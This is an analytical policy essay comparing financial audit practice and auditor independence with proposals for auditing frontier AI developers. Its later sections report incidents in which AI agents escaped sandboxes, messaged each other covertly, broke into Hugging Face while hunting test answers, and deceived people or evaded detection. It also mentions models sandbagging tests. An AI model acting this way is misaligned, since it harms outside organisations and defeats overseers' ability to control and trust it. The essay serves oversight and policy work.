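A company's managers first prepare its financial statements, which consist of assertions that an outsider can test. If the balance sheet lists $50 million of goods, the managers are asserting that the goods exist, that the company owns them and that they are worth that much. Accounting standards supply the criteria for judging these assertions. For instance, they specify when a company may count an order as revenue, so the auditor doesn't have to define revenue.

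The auditor then gathers evidence by visiting warehouses, asking banks to confirm balances and tracing invoices to deliveries. Nobody can check every transaction, so auditors take samples. If a random sample of 300 invoices contains no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the error rate. Auditors also test internal controls, such as a rule that a second person must approve large payments.

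An error in a company's accounts is material if it would probably affect the decisions of people who rely on them. Auditors often start with a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit, or $10 million for a company earning $200 million. A smaller error can still be material if it turns a loss into a profit. Auditors had no duty to look for immaterial errors under the PCAOB's *AS 1001*, an American standard that has since lapsed.

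Its replacement, PCAOB's *AS 1000*, requires "reasonable assurance" that the statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. *AU-C Section 200.06* (2019), from a parallel set of American standards, defines this as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The auditor must make audit risk, the risk of giving the wrong opinion on materially misstated accounts, acceptably low. In its simplest form,

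audit risk = chance of a material misstatement × chance that the auditor misses it

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 40% chance that the accounts are materially wrong and wants an audit risk of 5%. The audit may then miss no more than one in eight such misstatements (0.05 / 0.40). Auditors mostly use judgement rather than exact figures, but the formula explains why they do more work on a company they distrust.

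An auditor's clean opinion means only that a company's accounts are fairly presented, in all material respects, under accounting standards, not that the business is sound or its products are safe. A dangerous product affects the accounts only through its financial consequences, such as money set aside for lawsuits. American auditors must warn readers if they seriously doubt that a company will survive another year, but that warning is also a judgement about its finances.

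Many readers of financial statements expect more assurance than an audit can provide. Grant Thornton, an audit firm, objected that the proposed version of AS 1000 could widen this "expectations gap". Audit firms have an interest in keeping expectations low. The chief accountant of the SEC, the US securities regulator, stressed in *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* that looking for fraud is part of an auditor's job.

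### What an AI developer would assert

The system card, a developer's report on its tests of a particular model, is a better equivalent of a financial statement than the developer's safety framework is. The framework consists mostly of promises about what the developer will do, so it is closer to a set of audit criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also compares system cards to financial statements, and likens a developer's safety and security measures to internal controls.

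But here the company has written its own criteria. If a manufacturer could choose its own definition of profit, an auditor might confirm that it had applied the definition correctly, but investors would learn very little. Brundage and colleagues add that verification has limited value when the claim is trivial, such as "we thought about safety before deploying this system". They therefore want auditors to also judge developers against laws, outside standards and good practice. They concede that nobody has yet produced a detailed, widely accepted set of criteria, and that existing laws mostly require a developer to have some kind of safety policy.

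Materiality is just as hard to define. Financial auditors can use money to compare errors in wages, sales and debts, but there is no common unit for comparing a mistaken test score with a missing security log. One workable rule might be to count an error as material if correcting it would have changed the decision to release the model or the safeguards around it. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and it reports a score of 31%. The error is immaterial if the true score is 34%, but material if it is 55%.

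Many real thresholds have no such number. Brundage and colleagues also point out that a simple act, such as disabling a safety feature, can have large consequences, so the size of an error or change is a poor guide to its importance.

### Auditing the procedure and auditing the truth

Suppose a system card states that "the model does not cross our biological threshold". Under the developer's framework, a model crosses that threshold if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon. The framework also requires certain tests with the safeguards off, a review by outside biologists and the approval of a named executive.

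To check whether the company followed this procedure, an auditor could ask whether the test logs match the published scores, whether the company released the version it tested, and whether the executive signed before the release. These questions have definite answers, and an auditor with access to the records could settle most of them in a few weeks.

The conclusion could still be false if the testers used a weak harness, or if the model recognised the test and did badly on purpose. A company could also skip half of its procedure and still release a harmless model. To check the conclusion itself, the auditor would need evidence about what people can do with the model, perhaps from a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, which took eight weeks and still gave an uncertain answer. The formula for audit risk is not much help, because nobody knows how often the available tests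 would miss a dangerous model.

An auditor can also assess whether the procedure, if followed, would be good enough to support the conclusion. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of this kind. OpenAI had tested whether someone could train its downloadable model gpt-oss-120b further until it reached dangerous thresholds. METR reviewed OpenAI's method and recommended changes, but did not test the model.

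Auditors distinguish between how a control is designed and whether it works in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had written policies for managing risks and incidents but failed to fix known software vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2017. A reviewer who read only the policies could have approved of them. Interviews and incident records would have been more informative. However, a control can work as designed and still rely on a test that measures the wrong thing.

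Financial auditors have this problem to a lesser degree because accounting rules partly define the quantities in the accounts. If a company applies the revenue rules correctly to real sales, its revenue figure is right. No such rule can make a claim about biological weapons right. The nearest financial equivalent is probably a bank's estimate of how many borrowers will default. Even after an auditor checks the bank's data and method, the estimate may prove far too low. However, borrowers default often enough for the auditor to compare last year's estimate with what happened.

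### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is the most detailed plan so far for audits of this kind. Miles Brundage, of the research group AVERI, wrote it with contributors from more than 20 organisations. Some of those organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, already test models for developers and could get more work if companies adopted the plan.

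As Brundage and colleagues define it, a frontier AI audit is one in which outsiders rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to information that isn't public. The audit covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

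Audits of AI developers would examine the whole company as well as its latest model. A developer may protect its public product well while its staff use a more dangerous version internally. Good safeguards on the public product also make little difference if an attacker can steal the model's weights and run them without safeguards.

No single audit could establish all this with equal confidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table gives their January 2026 judgements, and they describe the costs as very uncertain.

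| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, ability to switch some safeguards off, selected documents and interviews | Hidden abilities, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Feasible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of the models' internal workings, sample logs, safety cases, decision records, staff across the company | Secret training runs, skilled fraud, problems outside the samples | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
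| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data, people and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

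Only AAL-1 was feasible when the paper was written. The paper recommends it as a minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time. The dates in the table depend on large investments starting soon. AAL-4 is partly for agreements between countries that don't trust each other, such as the United States and China.

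Brundage and colleagues count among the first AAL-1 audits METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, the risk that its models might deliberately undermine people's work. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the most sensitive evidence. The review provided useful outside scrutiny, but an accountant would hesitate to call it an audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 would not meet the standards for an audit in some other fields.

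In the sample AAL-1 conclusion given by Brundage and colleagues, the auditors found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That is much weaker than saying that it couldn't. Auditors at the first two levels also assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, whereas financial auditors must seek reasonable assurance against fraud as well as error, although they often miss fraud, as Brundage and colleagues note. Someone used to company accounts would therefore probably read too much into a statement that a developer "passed its audit" at AAL-1 or AAL-2.

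The higher levels mainly make it harder for a developer to hide something. In the sample conclusion for AAL-2, for example, the auditors report that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure. Deeper access also helps auditors check whether a claim is true, because they can attack the model with every safeguard off and look for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. But no level supplies the missing science, so in the biological example, an AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company had reported its test honestly even if the test measured the wrong thing.

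### Auditors on the company's payroll

Gomez and colleagues propose that developers also set up internal audit, a function common in banks and listed companies. Internal auditors usually work for the company but report to its board, and stay separate from the teams whose work they check. They could fill the assurance role that the European code of practice requires.

An internal audit could cover three subjects. Model audits check for dangerous abilities and for safeguards that fail. System audits cover the surrounding defences, such as how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. Governance audits examine whether the right people make decisions with the right information. Model audits give the most direct evidence about danger, but they cost the most, delay releases and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay valid the longest, so a company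 that wants to look well run without spending much has a reason to choose them, even though they reveal the least about its models.

A yearly audit plan can also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still directing the cyberattacks in which criminals used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign carried out mostly by AI. Gomez and colleagues suggest shorter reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, and automated checks for the controls that change fastest.

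The main advantage of internal auditors is that they can inspect sensitive material without sending it outside the company. An outside auditor who can't see technical evidence should offer only limited assurance. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. Brundage and colleagues reply that internal audit on its own isn't independent enough for outsiders to rely on. Both can be right, because the board needs to know whether controls work even if the public can't rely on an internal audit alone.

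NTIA drew a related lesson from comments on financial assurance, which is that listed companies that develop or use AI could assess their internal controls over AI risk every year. An outside auditor could then attest to that assessment, as already happens with financial reporting. Other commenters wanted auditors to disclose their methods and terms of engagement, because AI audits can cover such different questions. Supporters of the financial model included PwC, an accounting firm and so an interested party, which told NTIA that policymakers should treat financial reporting as the gold standard.

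### Auditing before the criteria exist

One objection is that auditing AI developers is premature, because an auditor without agreed criteria can only certify paperwork. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) make a version of this argument in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*: outside audits need credible standards, and weak ones can do harm by making a company look safe. They propose a permanent board to keep revising the standards rather than a fixed list, because a standard written for ChatGPT at its release would have been badly inadequate about a year later.

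Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to examine how developers build a model, because tampering with the training data may leave no visible trace in the finished product. Some checks on procedure are therefore worthwhile, since a record of where the training data came from may be the only evidence that nobody corrupted it.

Supporters of early audits can reply that accounting standards and auditing developed together. Brundage and colleagues trace modern auditing to the 19th century, when foreign investors were financing American railroads. American law began requiring audits of listed companies after the crash of 1929, but the country's present accounting standard-setter gained official recognition only in 1973. Auditing standards also developed gradually. According to the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, AS 1000 replaced rules that the accounting profession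 had written for itself and the oversight board had adopted "on an interim basis" in 2003.

Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, expect something similar for AI. They want the government to require audits by professional auditors, with set standards and official oversight, and predict a "virtuous cycle" as the public comes to value audits and the requirements expand. In one invented example, an insurer promises fair prices, but an auditor finds that its AI overcharges some neighbourhoods because it relies on old accident data. That audit would work well even without mature standards, because the auditor could submit test applications and compare the prices.

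The history of financial auditing supports starting audits of AI developers before the criteria are complete. An early railroad auditor could count the cash and check that the locomotives existed before there was a national accounting standard. An auditor of an AI developer can likewise check whether the company ran its tests, released the version it tested and kept its filters on. Disputes over these audits would also show where the profession needs common rules.

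An auditor has much less to count when checking a claim about a biological threshold than when checking financial statements. Financial auditors were also regularly corrected, because companies with clean opinions sometimes collapsed and investigators could work out what the auditors had missed. If an auditor wrongly agrees that a model is below a biological threshold, nothing may happen for years, and the error might be discovered only through an attack. Auditors will probably develop good criteria for records and controls through practice, but the criteria for catastrophic abilities will have to come from research. Until they do, an auditor who has checked only the procedure should state that the company followed it, not that the model is below the threshold.

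## Independence of testers and auditors

An audit is of little use if the auditor won't report what it finds. Auditor independence means freedom from financial and other ties that could bias the auditor's judgement. It depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, who controls access and publication, who may later hire the auditor's staff, and who inspects the auditor's own work. Most reforms have changed only some of these, including those that followed the best-known American audit failure.

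### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms. Shortform's *Arthur Andersen* puts Enron's payments to the firm in 2000 at $52 million. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that $27 million was for consulting, which leaves about $25 million for the audit. Andersen could have lost both fees if it had angered Enron's managers. "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client," the Yale accounting professor Rick Antle told the newspaper.

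Andersen's most damaging decisions concerned four deals called the Raptors. Enron owned investments that were losing value, and it set up separate companies that promised to cover the losses. These companies owned little besides claims on Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself instead of passing the risk to somebody else. To keep each company off its books, Enron needed an independent investor in it. A partnership run by Enron's own staff put in $30 million each time, on the understanding that it would get the money back within six months with about $10 million in profit. Andersen agreed that this counted as an independent investment.

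A U.S. Senate report of July 2002 found that the Raptors had offset almost $1 billion of losses in a year. In September 2001 Andersen changed its mind about the accounting. The next month Enron took a $710 million charge to earnings and cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion, and investors sold their shares.

Andersen told Congress it had made "honest errors", according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen in second Enron probe* (2001). It also said it had ordered the destruction of thousands of documents and emails after learning of an official investigation, according to Democracy Now!'s *Money and Connections Bought Enron Power*. The destruction makes it harder to believe that the errors were honest, but it doesn't prove that the fees caused them. Antle said at the time that nobody had enough information to judge.

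Fees can influence even an honest auditor, because audits depend on judgement. Enron's auditor had to judge whether an investor was independent enough, and the $52 million a year that Enron paid it made the answer Enron wanted easier to give. Individual accountants also had reason to please Enron, which had hired dozens of their colleagues. Testers of AI models face many similar judgements, such as how strong a harness to use or how to score a model that cheats.

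### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. It gives the job of hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor to an audit committee of independent directors, rather than to the managers who prepare the accounts. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years. An accounting firm must wait a year before auditing a company again if one of the company's top executives worked on its audit while at the firm.

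The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can punish them. Before 2002, the large audit firms mostly reviewed one another. The Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal* lists the profession's poor self-governance among the failings Congress examined.

But the audited company still pays its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, note that three former chairmen of the SEC, the securities regulator, had also asked Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly. Congress didn't do so. A new partner at the same firm may review the accounts afresh, but still has a valuable client to keep.

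### What the inspectors found

The PCAOB inspects audit firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits and check, among other things, whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinions. The table gives the share of inspected audits that failed this check at the "Big Four" firms, which audit about 80% of the American stock market by value. The figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025) and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026).

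| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits without enough evidence | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Twenty years after Sarbanes-Oxley, inspectors thought the largest firms had signed about a quarter of the inspected audits without enough evidence. Across all inspected firms, the rate in 2023 was 46%. The PCAOB (2026) warns that a deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean misstated accounts. Its inspectors also pick many audits because they look risky, so these rates may not hold for audits in general.

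The fall to 8% may mean that audits have improved or that the PCAOB's inspections have weakened. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, raises the second possibility on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Since 2025 the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year, and Kramer puts the odds of this being chance at 1 in 6,000. Audit firms can also challenge draft findings confidentially, first before the board and then before the SEC. The board's chairman and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work for Ernst & Young, and neither body has said whether they stayed out of the firm's case.

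Kramer admits that this is speculation. The rate was already 12% in 2020, so 8% is less surprising than the fall from 20% suggests. Inspectors were also still finding many faults elsewhere. Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, gives 2025 rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, the two smaller firms in the same batch of reports. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) puts the rate for audits of brokerages at 66%. But Kramer suspects leniency only towards the largest and most influential firms, and these figures don't rule that out.

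### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Economists have tested in an experiment what happens when the audited company neither chooses nor pays its auditor. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who cheated. But auditors and factories told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it usually cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making up numbers.

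All 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions took part in the two-year experiment. Half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. These are the back-checks.
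- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often only just within it. Under the new one, they were 80% less likely to do this. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the old system had led auditors to misreport even though they could do honest work under different rules.

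Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most reason to cut pollution because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. This is unusually good evidence that independent auditing can reduce harm as well as improve reporting.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, though other evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The experiment also can't show that rotation was useless, but false reports were common under the old system even though it already limited auditors to three years.

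An AI regulator could copy much of this by collecting a fee from every developer, assigning evaluators by lot and having a second team repeat some of the tests. But a lottery needs many qualified evaluators, and AI has few. Repeat tests are also harder to use for AI models than for smoke measurements. A second team can rerun a hacking test on the same model and harness and compare the scores, but no instrument can settle a disagreement about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

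### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

In aviation, the people best able to check an aircraft usually work for its maker. The FAA has too few engineers to examine every detail, so it delegates compliance findings to manufacturers' employees. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually. Under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose them itself, and they reported to Boeing managers.

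For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. False readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test and didn't tell the agency.

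The committee also found that FAA managers had in some cases overruled their own specialists at Boeing's urging, so being paid by the government doesn't guarantee independence either.

In December 2020 Congress changed the system but kept delegation. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who acts for it and assign its own safety advisers to them. The law penalises managers who interfere with these employees, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. It also limits what the FAA can delegate on new critical design features until the agency has checked the assumptions behind them. Boeing still pays its employees who do this work. Congress evidently judged that the FAA couldn't replace their knowledge, so it tried to protect them from their employer instead.

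### Evaluators who need an invitation

AI developers have even more control over their outside evaluators than Enron had over Andersen, because no federal law requires developers to use outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators usually get confidential access through private contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms. The developer can strongly influence when the evaluation happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the results. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* adds that companies grant this access one release at a time.

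Under these terms, an evaluator that takes no money from developers still depends on them for access. If it publishes something embarrassing about one model, the developer can decline to invite it to test the next. Evaluators do sometimes publish unfavorable findings, as METR did about cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But readers can't know which evaluations never took place or which findings stayed private.

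In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This should give evaluators clearly better access. An embedded evaluator could watch a decision develop over months, whereas a visiting one may get a finished model shortly before release. Large banks have had resident government examiners for many years.

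A bank can't send its examiners away, and public supervisors pay them. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* points out that AI companies, by contrast, can limit outside evaluators' access or dispense with them altogether. Embedded evaluators may also come to share the company's outlook. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, though, better incentives made auditors more truthful. Embedded evaluators would probably be more independent if a common fund paid them and they had a guaranteed right to publish.

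### Where evaluators work next

Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them learned at the companies they now examine. In 2024 the US government's AI Safety Institute chose Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. According to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*, he had run a team at OpenAI and founded an independent research centre.

People also move the other way. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, advises California on how to check AI companies' safety claims. By the time the report came out in November, one author had joined Anthropic, another had joined a California state agency, and one of the report's advisers had joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and nothing suggests that they affected its advice. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to please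 it, and rules about fees will not change that.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI developers and auditors in either direction. An evaluator who has never trained a large model may not know where to look, and in such a small field, a ban of several years could keep out the people who do. A year, as in Sarbanes-Oxley, seems a reasonable start. It could apply only to people who evaluated the developer they want to join, so that the developer couldn't reward a favourable report with an immediate job.

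### State audit laws and the White House accord

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026, requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year from 2028. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit covers the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls for complying, and the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety.

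The act deals with several of the ties that compromised Andersen. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor the access it reasonably needs. Carahsoft, a technology reseller, says in its summary of the law that a redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the state.

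The developer still chooses and pays its auditor. A ban on fees that depend on the result prevents crude bribes, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again next year. The factories in Gujarat had the same power over their auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied". That leaves room for judgement, which a valued client can influence. Illinois could adopt the Gujarat method fairly cheaply by keeping a list of qualified auditors and assigning them itself.

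Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Two California bills from 2025 tried to regulate the auditors instead. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state, which would also take reports of misconduct. SB 813, as first introduced, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. That protection would have given developers more reason to look for a lenient certifier, so the state would have needed to watch the certifiers closely.

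Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Without such a body, a state that receives an audit report has little way of knowing whether the auditor did the work.

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. These provisions resemble those of Sarbanes-Oxley, but the accord is voluntary, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley is a law with an inspector to check the auditors. The Associated Press reports that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor whether companies comply with the accord. A company could appoint an agreeable auditor, give it a narrow task and still claim to have honoured the agreement.

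### Public and private testers

Some of these problems disappear if the government does the testing itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared audits in nine high-risk industries, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, company accounts and medical software. Governments tended to do more of the auditing when an accident could badly hurt outsiders, when the risks were uncertain, and when auditors needed sensitive information or had to inspect a product closely. Private auditors were more common in large markets with many firms, where efficiency matters more.

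For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the tests most important for safety, especially those in which testers can see some or all of a model's internal workings. They say private firms, under public oversight, could audit a developer's management and security and run tests that require only the model's answers.

The study describes which arrangements exist and doesn't measure how well they work. It covers only nine industries, and some of its measurements are rough. For example, it estimates public concern about a risk from the number of news search results. Aviation is one of its cases of heavy government involvement, but that involvement didn't prevent the 737 MAX failures. The recommended division still makes sense, because the tests that need the deepest access would reveal the most to a thief or a foreign government, and public bodies can more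 easily get security clearances for their staff.

The United States would need a much larger agency than it has now to test frontier AI itself. Stein and colleagues estimate that a big jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees for this work. The American testing centre gets $10 million a year, enough to employ only 50 people at $200,000 each if it spent everything on staff.

### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

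In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the industry pay for the testing through a Frontier AI Standards Body. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerages. The brokerages fund it, and the SEC supervises it. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first, and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan.

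The Council on Foreign Relations considers the plan's form reasonable but worries about its funding. It compares the plan to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is a little unfair because rating agencies competed for customers, so a company could switch to a more generous one. A developer couldn't do that if there were only one compulsory body, so in that respect the plan is better than the Illinois law.

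FINRA also requires board members who represent the public to outnumber those from the industry. The council warns that this protection can weaken over time if the public members develop conflicts of interest.

A more basic difficulty is that the industry is so small. FINRA oversees thousands of brokerages, so it can discipline one without losing much income or upsetting most of its members. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. Each would pay a large share of the new body's budget, and most of the body's experts would come from those same companies. If two or three of them objected to a test, the body might find it hard to insist on it.

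The council would therefore let industry pay for shared testing tools, but only money from outside the industry would fund work to define "safe" and "tested". This is a good division because a company that influenced the definitions would have little need to influence the testers.

### Independence from the government

A public tester takes no money from developers but depends on the politicians who oversee it. The American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from its name and told it to put more emphasis on competitiveness and foreign threats, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

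In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who didn't want to be named, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. The centre has no permanent director. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

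Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. It could use the money, since its British counterpart has about eight times its budget. No evidence has emerged that anyone has changed a finding. But an administration that wants the United States to lead in AI has an interest in American models doing well in tests. It could also use bad results against a company it disliked.

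Putting the tester outside the government wouldn't fully protect it from political control. The PCAOB is legally a private corporation, funded by fees from companies and brokerages. Yet the SEC appoints its board and approves its budget, which let a new administration replace most of the PCAOB's leaders within about a year.

A duty to publish may be a better protection. The law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on every inspection of a listed company's auditor, and Kramer says no other American regulator with inspection powers has such a duty. These reports allowed him to notice that 8% looked odd and ask for an explanation. Congress could place a similar duty on the testing centre, with an exception for details that would help an attacker. The centre currently publishes nothing on how safely models perform, so outsiders have no figures to check for changes.

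## Harm before release and changes after it

A single check just before release makes sense if the product harms few people before release and changes little afterwards. Both conditions roughly hold for drugs and aircraft, but frontier models differ on both. Experimental drugs do sometimes hurt people, as in London in 2006, when six healthy volunteers suffered organ failure after taking the first human doses of a new antibody. But nobody else had taken it, and the six had agreed to the risk. A prototype aircraft mainly endangers its crew. After approval, every tablet contains the same molecule and every new aircraft follows the certified design.

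### Models that never reach the market

A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, but an AI model that its developer abandons before release can still be run. A thief could run a stolen copy, and the developer's own staff may run the model with access to company computers that no customer could give it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Evaluators examined the companies' most capable internal models and judged that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it very hard to stop.

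The Hugging Face attack came four months later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model the company never intended to release. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack on 898 tasks, including 198 that none of them had solved. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some found ways to leave each other messages and get online, then broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed in the messages. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

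A regulator that examined models only before release would never have seen the main model. A test of the finished product might also have reassured it. OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the same hacking test when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and instructions. The company had left such protections off to learn what the models could do, which is good practice in a capability evaluation but makes the evaluation itself dangerous.

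KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes another unreleased OpenAI model that escaped its closed environment that summer and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such escapes, and warned that other companies' silence didn't mean they had had none. By September, Mission Local had reported that systems at Meta and Anthropic had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. It also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

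METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to deceive people or avoid detection. The list isn't limited to unreleased models. It includes only documented incidents, so it can't be used to calculate how often they occur.

Ordinary security failures contributed to these incidents, and nobody is known to have been injured, so one could argue that they show a need for better computer security rather than a new kind of approval. But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and the damage was limited partly because the agents were looking for test answers. A release check would not have protected the company from agents looking for something more dangerous.

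### Checks before and during training

Drug and aircraft regulators also act before release. A company needs the FDA's permission before it first gives a drug to a person, and a special experimental certificate from the FAA before it flies a prototype. At that stage neither agency knows how well the product will work, so both mostly examine the arrangements for testing it.

An AI regulator could similarly require permission before a developer trains a very capable model or tests it with its safeguards off. Inspectors would ask how the developer isolates the model, who watches it and who can stop the test. These questions would have been useful at OpenAI, which had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but didn't run it on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI believes its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made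 that estimate after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

*Certified Safe* would require authorisation before training. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that certain modifications after pre-training might also need approval, as might operating a large data centre that trains or stores regulated models. Ro Khanna, a California congressman, told Mission Local that he wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for successful results.

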